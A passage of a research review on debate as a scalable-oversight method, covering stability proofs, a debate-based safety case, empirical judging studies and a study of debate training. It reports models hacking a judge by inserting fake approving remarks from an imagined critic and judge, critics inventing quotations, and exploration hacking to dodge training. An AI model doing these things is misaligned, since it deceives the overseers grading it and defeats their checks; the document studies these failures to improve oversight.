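such that the weights add up to at least 1 in every set of sub-claims whose reversal would reverse the conclusion. With 66 supporting papers, any such set must include at least 17 of them. A weight of 1/17 on each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. The critic then picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the false sub-claims form one of these sets, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

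The same risk applies at each round, so a liar loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table shows this minimum for arguments that split each claim into 99 parts.

| Type of argument | ρ | Minimum chance in one round | Minimum chance over three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with 66 said to be true | Just under 4 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Majority, with 50 said to be true | 50 | 1/50 | 1/125,000 |
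| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1/99 | 1/970,299 |

Checking everything at the end of three rounds would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. With ρ = 4, the corresponding number is 4³ = 64, and 191 separate debates would have a 95% chance of catching a liar at least once. A protocol with a limit of 4 immediately rejects the arguments in the other two rows.

These figures assume that the person judging the final claim is always right. If each verdict instead had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an honest answerer would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. Counting losses could still distinguish a liar, who would lose at least 2.5% of debates, from an honest answerer, who would lose only 1%, but this would take many more debates.

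### Why honesty is now a dominant strategy

An honest answerer with a suitable argument wins every debate, whatever the critic does. The critic's method also works against any answerer, because the weights depend only on the argument it is given. Li and colleagues therefore describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both players. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover it faces. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when neither player has to keep adapting to the other.

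The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. But a liar may still win 63 of 64 debates in the example, so it becomes likely to lose only when the debate is repeated. The result covers only questions where the honest answerer can find a low-sensitivity argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose the critic and judge together can ask for m human judgements. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is a false version of the argument that they can distinguish from the true one with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, they need at least 58 judgements to be right 95% of the time.

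The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole argument from the start and the critic is honest. For any plan of checks, a liar can put its false answers in places that are rarely checked, so a cleverer way to pick sub-claims can't remove the limit. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't avoid the limit either, because its judge checks one step only after the critic has gone through the whole argument.

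Like the work on doubly-efficient debate, the proof treats human judgement as a black box. It also assumes that the final questions are all different. A protocol that relaxed the black-box assumption might do better, but Li and colleagues doubt that the methods behind IP = PSPACE would help, because the players would need something like the source code of human judgement. They also leave open whether a critic that can solve the same problems as the answerer could make use of that ability.

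### How much of the problem remains

Beth Barnes objected to the stability condition in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She admired the technical work but argued that it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is doing this without also rejecting good arguments. She also said the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original write-up.

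Stability rules out arguments in which errors can accumulate. A mathematical proof with 99 necessary steps fails the condition for ρ = 4, even if every step is correct and the prover knows it. Barnes was commenting on the 2025 version, but her objection applies equally to the corrected version and to the October 2026 protocol, which handles the same class of problems. The lower bound supports her objection, since it shows that protocols with only black-box access to human judgement can't avoid this restriction.

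Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, agreed with her. He said the team wanted more debates with human participants and datasets designed to test for obfuscated arguments, because earlier experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. According to the post, the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. The post describes a proof, based on the old definition, that they exist when there is enough independent evidence. A judge would still have to know that the evidence was independent. Three studies that used the same faulty data, for example, would count as only one piece of evidence.

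Brown-Cohen and colleagues still think the condition is reasonable for questions that depend on human judgement. An argument that fails unless 99 uncertain judgements are all exactly right deserves suspicion. They suggest having a program check mathematical claims written in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help with mathematics, but some practical arguments also have many necessary steps that nobody can write in Lean.

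Barnes saw two ways in which debate might still work. Obfuscated arguments might be rare, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a new protocol might detect whether the debaters could have found a flaw if one existed. A proof that a primality test works passes this check because a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed step is right, but the claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in some range fails it.

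Another reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is but the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same knowledge. A much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Training may also fail to find the strategies in the proofs. *When Debate Fails* (2026) trained small models on a prover-estimator game and found degenerate play. Larger models might not fail in the same way, but the result shows that proving a good equilibrium exists doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover trains against an opponent that has adapted to it.

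### What a developer would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe. It imagines a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The agent runs in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, then returns something like a research paper before the developer resets the data centre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

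| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the players close to the best strategies in the game | Reward has levelled off, and tests show that the players haven't avoided better strategies | No reliable test of this kind exists |
| With those strategies, the agent is almost always right | A proof about the protocol, and trials of the human judges | No evidence yet that the relevant arguments are stable, and human errors may be systematic |
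| The error rate stays low in use | Debate training continues during deployment | Too slow if a few errors could do great harm |
| The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Limited access to the outside world, regular resets and repeated debates about each final paper | Depends on how few bad actions could cause serious harm |

Support for the second claim relied on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. The later correction shows why a developer would need to check the proof carefully, including whether the definition of stability fits the arguments the developer's models actually make. The protocol also has no defence against a prover that defines the same word differently in different sub-claims, because the human judge sees only the last sub-claim.

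As with majority-vote labels, shared errors in human judgement are a bigger worry than random ones. The sketch suggests testing judges on mathematics, where the answers are known, but good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers.

Exploration is the main gap in the first claim. A model learns only from the strategies it tries, so it can settle into a way of playing that looks stable because it never tried a better one. A capable model might do this deliberately, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a critic might avoid a certain kind of good objection because training would reinforce it. The reward would level off as it does at an equilibrium, even though the answerer was still giving false answers without being caught.

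One proposed test is to freeze the answerer and keep training the critic against it. If the answerer's reward falls sharply, the earlier training had missed some good objections. If it doesn't, there is some evidence that the players had explored enough, though the critic might still be holding back. Other ideas include training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, and looking inside the network for signs that it has avoided some strategies. The sketch leaves open how to get a robust guarantee from any of these methods, and takes the view that a developer couldn't yet make a strong safety argument based on debate.

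## When does hearing a debate help a weaker judge?

The proofs about debate assume players who have already found good strategies. Researchers today can test the simpler question of whether a judge decides more accurately after reading a debate between existing models. They don't train the debaters, which argue in ordinary prose without the splitting rules from the proofs. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies this looser format.

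### What to compare a debate with

The simplest baseline for debate is a judge who answers the question alone. In a second baseline, consultancy, a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. Experimenters often assign that answer, so that the adviser defends a wrong one about half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it thinks is right.

Consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, is an easy baseline to beat because nobody opposes the adviser when that answer is false. Debate can therefore outperform consultancy and still leave the judge no better off than with no help. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) adds that experiments designed around debate don't generalise to other ways of supervising a stronger model, and proposes a common benchmark.

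The first positive results came from reading comprehension. The debaters could read a long passage, while the judge saw only short, verified quotes from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) both used this design. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) added tasks with no hidden passage.

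| Study | Task | What the judge lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Questions about a passage | The passage | Debate beat consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Questions about a passage | The passage | Debate helped people and weaker models, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Passages, mathematics, code, logic and images | The passage in one task, ability in the others | Smaller gains over consultancy; without a hidden passage, little gain over the judge alone and sometimes a loss |

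A judge who hasn't read the passage can do little more than guess, so any genuine quote helps. Some of the early gains therefore came from retrieving evidence rather than testing arguments. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Hiding the text is also a poor way to simulate judging a highly capable AI system, which might out-reason its judge even when both have the same documents.

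### When the critic is better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal show the judge the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. They chose programming problems and logic puzzles so that they could check each verdict. The critic may agree with the answerer, which makes open consultancy a fair comparison. They added competition mathematics in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

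The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect answers. If 61% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 61% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 38 on the table's 0–100 scale.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate | Change in acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
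| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | +0.28 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 | +0.26 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 | +0.29 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 | +0.02 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 | +0.13 |
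| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 | +0.12 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 | +0.05 |

The last column compares full debate with consultancy, using the published changes in balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers, a, and on incorrect ones, 1 − b. It equals (1 + a − b)/2, so the acceptance gap a − b changes by twice as much. The three smallest changes could be due to chance.

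Debate beats consultancy in the other five rows, but that doesn't always mean debate helped the judge. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 68.2 with an adviser, 74.6 with a debate and 75.0 with the answer alone. The debate barely changed the judge's score, and it beat consultancy only because the adviser misled the judge.

In the original code and logic experiments, debate helped when the critic could classify answers as right or wrong better than the judge could from the answer alone. With the large Qwen, Gemini and Opus pairs, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. The other two pairs gained nothing from debate. The critic's advantage over the judge was only 0.7 points in the smaller Qwen pair and slightly below zero in the gpt-oss pair. The more familiar gap, between checking answers and producing them, did not predict where debate would help, because all five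 debaters were better at checking.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts from the gpt-oss judge. It had done its own checking in 82% of them under consultancy but only 31% after a debate, when it summarised the critic's claims instead. The judges that benefited from debate checked the answer in at least 88% of correct verdicts in both formats.

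This second part of the explanation is weaker than it looks, because the review of checking covered only correct verdicts. In the programming tasks, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how often it reached the right verdict, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains part of the drop. Even so, *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic.

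A better judge gains less from hearing a debate. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's programming transcripts to a 122B judge instead of the 35B one, the consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5 while the debate score barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. Debate's advantage therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Simpler instructions for the original judge also cut the advantage, to 7.3 points.

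One critique gave most of the benefit. In the pairs that gained on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. A second adviser helped less than a critic. The second adviser raised the larger Qwen judge's score on code by two points, which could be chance, and lowered the smaller one's by nearly six.

The original experiments had only five judge-critic pairs, so the critic's advantage could be a proxy for general ability. Each judge came from the same model family as its critic or a closely related one, so the two may miss the same errors. One reader of the post objected that a critic that is allowed to agree is just part of a more elaborate grader, and that the adversarial version is the one that needs testing. The team agreed that its format isn't adversarial and said it wants to test both kinds.

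### People changed their minds in the right direction

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used factual claims about ten technologies and discoveries that few people know well. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for research and then decided the idea wasn't viable.

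Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended statements the researchers assigned them, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. Every judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The models in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Format | Before | After | Change beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| 80 people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
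| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The percentages for people are based on small samples. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the true statement, and of the 38 who were right, four switched to the false one. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it. Consultancy still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, without making them more accurate.

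The two groups of people started ten points apart, so their final scores are less informative than these switches. With groups this small, the nine-point difference between 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance.

The paper's largest human result is a rise in the accuracy of group votes from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the experiment, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate, most of whom had never met, into 72 groups of three. They then calculated each group's answer, giving more weight to more confident members. This weighted vote was right for 33 groups before the debate and 47 after it. The result compares the same groups before and after reading, not groups with single judges or debate with consultancy.

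Weighting votes by confidence added little to the final figure, since an ordinary majority vote was right for 45 groups after the debate. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with each other for three to ten minutes with no measurable gain in accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Why the model judges gained less

Most of the models averaged about 80% accuracy before the debate, which left little room for improvement, while people started near 50%. To lower the models' starting accuracy, the researchers told some of them to hold a true or false general belief about the technology. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy was then 52.3% before the debate and 50.8% after. Debate moved its answers further towards the belief it had been given. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones.

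Gemini 2.5 Pro did better under the same instructions, rising from 50.3% to 60.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the judge was instructed both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misunderstanding the debate.

Adding more model judges didn't reliably help, probably because copies of one model make the same mistakes. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies that could disagree, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Discussion did help panels of seven judges that mixed models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

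### Letting the advisers agree

A debate requires someone to keep defending the wrong answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method without this requirement. Two strong models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange.

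The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions for which exactly one of the two models had the right answer. These are the average accuracies over three sets of questions, two pairs of advisers and two weak judges:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, with both sides fixed | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

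The main comparison is between 62.1% and 49.2% for debate, but the debate score is easy to beat. One of the two answers was always right, so guessing would have scored 50%. On the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, judges who read debates scored only 33% to 44%. Reading two separate arguments worked better on average than reading a debate, and always choosing the better adviser would have beaten every method. A developer would need some questions with known answers to find out which adviser was better.

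The formula for the judge's accuracy shows where the improvement comes from. Let T be the share of questions on which the advisers end up agreeing on the right answer, F the share on which they agree on a wrong one, and q the judge's accuracy when they still disagree. If the judge accepts every agreed answer, its accuracy is

T + (1 − T − F)q.

In a debate the advisers never agree, so the accuracy is q. If q is the same in both formats, Disagreement Resolution is more accurate whenever T/(T + F) is greater than q, which means that when the advisers agree, they are right more often than the judge would be. This is a modest requirement when the judge is so weak that q is close to a half.

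The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method's score therefore mostly measures how often two models reach the correct answer by discussing it, and the judge adds almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers cooperate and reason in good faith. The method beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking but by only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When they gave the second pair's exchanges to stronger judges, debate did slightly better.

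### Does it matter whether a debater believes its side?

Experiments that assign sides treat arguing for a false statement as lying, but a model might believe the statement and defend it as readily as a true one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from being mistaken. They asked four models each of 300 moral and political questions five times and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped questions where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145.

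Before some debates, the researchers described to the debater a judge who would probably disagree with its belief, then let it choose a side. Debaters tended to choose the described judge's side over their own. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not have this persona and was instructed to stay objective. It found debaters more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared single arguments directly, it rated those written against the debater's belief as better, especially for clarity and relevance.

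The first of these findings somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it concerns sincerity rather than truth. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the judge became more accurate. If a model believes something false, the advantage of arguing sincerely would help the false side.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker also had a significant advantage, since it could reply to a speech that the first couldn't revise. In Elasky and colleagues' transcripts, the critic always speaks after the answerer, so speaking second may account for some of the critic's influence.

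When debaters choose their own side, they don't have to argue for answers they think are wrong, but a debate takes place only if they disagree. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) built a system in which two expert models debate when they disagree, each arguing only for the answer it holds. Across six tasks, some multilingual and some with images, the system consistently beat methods with a single expert.

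### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of these results are consistent with debate helping when it gives the judge a fact or objection that the judge would otherwise have missed, and the judge can tell that it is sound. The experiments differ in too many ways for any single factor to explain all the results.

A debate about a hidden passage meets both conditions almost by design, because the judge lacks the facts and a verified quote needs little checking. The people in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study also lacked facts, and many of them could apparently tell which side's account was coherent. When the debate is about a program, a critic can supply an input that makes the program fail, which gives the judge one case to work through. A graduate-level science question may offer no such shortcut, and a 4-billion-parameter judge can do little with two contradictory expert arguments.

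Debate may not help if the gap in ability between debater and judge is too small or too large. A judge nearly as capable as the critic would find most of the errors anyway, as the 122B Qwen judge did. A much weaker judge can't follow the argument, which may be why Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was far weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Human judges probably had the largest gap in factual knowledge, yet they gained more than any model did.

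Assigning sides makes the condition harder to meet, because one debater has to make the best case they can for a false answer. A critic who is allowed to agree with a correct answer gives the judge fewer false objections to sort through. This could explain some of the difference between the gains Elasky and colleagues found and the results with fixed sides, but none of these studies varied whether sides were assigned while keeping the task and models the same.

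A developer can test both parts of the condition on questions with known answers before relying on a debate. The critic should classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge should still reject the critic's mistakes. The larger Qwen judge came close to failing the second test.

### Better verdicts and better training

Debate raised the acceptance gap by more than 0.25 on some tasks, but the debaters were untrained. Training them on the judge's verdicts could shrink the gap again as they learn to exploit the judge.

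The critic's incentives are the clearest difference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic was not rewarded for persuading the judge, and its mistakes were mostly failures to object. A critic trained in a constant-sum game would be rewarded for persuading the judge, and it could easily mislead one that reaches the right verdict less than half the time when the critic is wrong.

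Disagreement Resolution could fail in the opposite way. If two advisers were rewarded whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, they could earn the reward by agreeing on any answer, as solvers do when they train on their own majority vote. Jiang and colleagues tested their method only on models that had not been trained with it, and left its use in training to later work.

Experiments that don't train the debaters can also miss benefits. Later speeches barely changed the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' debates, but an answerer trained to expect a reply might still learn to avoid claims it can't defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train debaters, and found that model judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately as a result. Training consultants to persuade had no such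 effect. They measured the judge's accuracy, so their results don't show whether the trained models would give better answers themselves.

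## Does training on debate reduce reward hacking?

Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotes. They assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and rewarded each according to the judge's final confidence in its answer. After training, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often, and the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story. Replying to each other seemed to matter little, since the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when it read two advisers who never saw each other's arguments. Training couldn't improve the debaters' own answers, because the researchers had assigned them.

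In a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the answerer choose its own answer and measured whether those answers improved.

### One round of training

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the answerer and the critic. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose parameters never change. The questions resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. One round goes like this:

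1. The answerer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The answerer earns r, the share of votes that accept its answer, and the critic earns 1 − r (0.75 and 0.25 if six of the eight votes accept it).
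5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model.

To determine which responses to reinforce, the training program picks one of the two turns at random and samples several responses for it. If it picks the critic's turn, the judge reads several critiques of the same solution. A critique that leaves six votes accepting the solution earns 0.25, while one that leaves two earns 0.75, so training makes critiques like the second more likely. If the program picks the answerer's turn, it compares several solutions, each followed by its own critique.

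In the debate runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results. For comparison, they also trained the same model with ordinary RLVR and with the judge grading solutions without a critic.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below this level but soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues wanted the policy to become more capable than the judge because they expect developers to use existing models to grade the more capable ones they are training.

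### A higher peak

The table gives the highest accuracy on held-out problems for each kind of training.

| Reward comes from | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% | Accuracy falls |
| The judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% | Accuracy stays level |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% | Accuracy stays level |

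Training on the judge alone scored 72.6, training with debate scored 74.7, and training on the correct answers scored 77.3. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the other two, or about 45%.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-only peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, when attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together. They also pooled the four debate runs, which had different word limits and instructions, after checking that the runs behaved alike.

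### Why staying at the peak matters more

The researchers needed the correct answers to find each peak. A developer who trains a model on open-ended research can watch only the reward. With a judge alone, the reward keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall, so the developer would probably train for too long. Training too long does less harm with debate because accuracy stays near its peak.

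To see why the reward misleads, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects FN correct answers and TN wrong ones. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. It has the same sign as the acceptance gap.

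Here is an invented example with 70 correct and 30 wrong answers at both stages:

| Stage | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The answers are no better at the later stage, but the reward has risen by 0.21 because the judge now accepts most of the wrong ones. The real runs with the judge alone followed this pattern, as the reward rose and the MCC fell steadily. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

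Developers may have other ways to tell when to stop training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces a measure based on the probabilities a policy gives to its own outputs. In the paper's experiments, it detected when a model trained with a weak scorer had stopped improving. If it also worked for judges like the one in the DeepMind study, a developer could stop near the peak without debate, and debate's main advantage would shrink to about two points.

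Part of the stability may also come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch was used to train the answerer's solutions. Both changes could delay judge hacking even without the critic. The paper reports no judge-only control run at the lower learning rate.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. In the debate runs, the answerer reached a plateau after about 40% of training and stayed there. Slow training alone also wouldn't explain the higher peak. But a longer run might show a decline that the lower learning rate had postponed.

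### What the model learned without a critic

The transcripts show how the answerer hacked the judge. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, in order, at various times of day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the different orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters after lunch.

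Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. The trained answerer stopped there, on the assumption that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch. But letter 9 might be finished already, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can come in any of k + 1 places or be missing from the list, so the correct answer is

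Σₖ C(7, k)(k + 2) = 704.

The solution then added approving comments from an imaginary critic and an imaginary judge. One line reads "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." Bob is the study's name for the critic, and even in runs without a critic, the answerer's instructions warn that Bob will examine the solution. In the vote the paper prints, the real judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted 128.

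When training was 30% complete, such impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions, and by 60% it appeared in almost all of them. The answerer also learned to write with authority, take mathematical shortcuts and declare problems flawed. Over the same run, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's parameters were frozen, so this change came entirely from the solutions it read.

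Tricks like these work on almost any question, which may be why they spread so quickly. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems, the model rewarded for correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the model tricks that it then uses on all the others.

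### What the debaters learned

The answerer didn't develop the same hacks when it faced a critic, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Citing an imaginary critic's approval is probably less persuasive when a real critique follows.

The critic learned to point out steps that the answerer had skipped or failed to justify. In one debate, the answerer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers, and got about 15.86. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no three real numbers give this value. The judge checked the claim and correctly rejected the answer, since the true minimum is about 15.97.

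The critic also learned to attack correct solutions. In another debate, it claimed that a sound argument about a geometric sequence contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution. At other times the critic quibbled over a problem's wording, such as whether it referred to real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

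In most runs, the critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because it gets no reward when every vote accepts the answer. Critics instructed to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Kenton and colleagues also describe critiques that used bold type and capitals to claim that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

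The researchers accept some dishonesty from the critic because a developer using the trained model would keep only the answerer's first response. The critic is there to make the reward for that response more accurate. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they admit that their own critic often fell short.

In the matches between saved versions, the critic also stopped making clear progress earlier than the answerer, after about 25% of training compared with 40%.

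### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The standard judge could check many answers by solving the problems itself. To test a judge that probably couldn't, the researchers switched off its private reasoning and limited its explanations to fewer than 50 words. They also tried adding a third turn, in which the answerer replies to the critique and receives the same reward as for its solution.

The weakened judge's verdicts were more stable with a critique than without one, and more stable still when a rebuttal was added. Its accuracy rose in the same order, and with the rebuttal it was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

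The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's, but with a rebuttal it declined at about the same rate as the standard judge's did with a critique alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the starting level. This agrees with Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which a small but positive acceptance gap slows learning without reversing it.

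The transcripts from these runs are less encouraging than the curves. When the answerer could not reply, the critic routinely invented quotations or claimed that the answerer had misread the question, and this easily swayed the weakened judge. When it could reply, the answerer used capitals, bold type and accusations of its own, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics. In one debate, the critic vaguely told the judge to look carefully at a derivative. The answerer explained why the derivative was right, and the judge accepted the correct answer.

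Slower training may again explain part of the result. The program picks at random which turn to train, so solutions get about half of the training when the debate has one critique and about a third when it also has a rebuttal.

### Players told to mislead

In another experiment, the researchers instructed the answerer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, but left the rewards unchanged. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to a peak similar to that under normal instructions, both with and without a critic. With the standard judge, training was still more stable with debate.

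Early in training, the answerer followed the instruction clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest whole number n such that n and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. The answerer found no solution in its working, then gave 1024 without explanation. That is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. The right answer is 4096. The judge got the eighth root wrong at first, then corrected itself and rejected the answer. Sometimes the answerer revealed the instruction, for instance by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

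Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally. Kenton and colleagues think this was an easier way to win than inventing errors the judge wouldn't notice.

In some runs with the weakened judge, the critic was instructed to defend wrong answers and attack correct ones. Defending a wrong answer loses the critic votes, but attacking a correct one can win them, so the reward discourages only the first behavior. Consistent with this, the critic kept inventing errors in correct solutions throughout training, and the judge often believed it. Answers improved almost as much as with an ordinary critic, although the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

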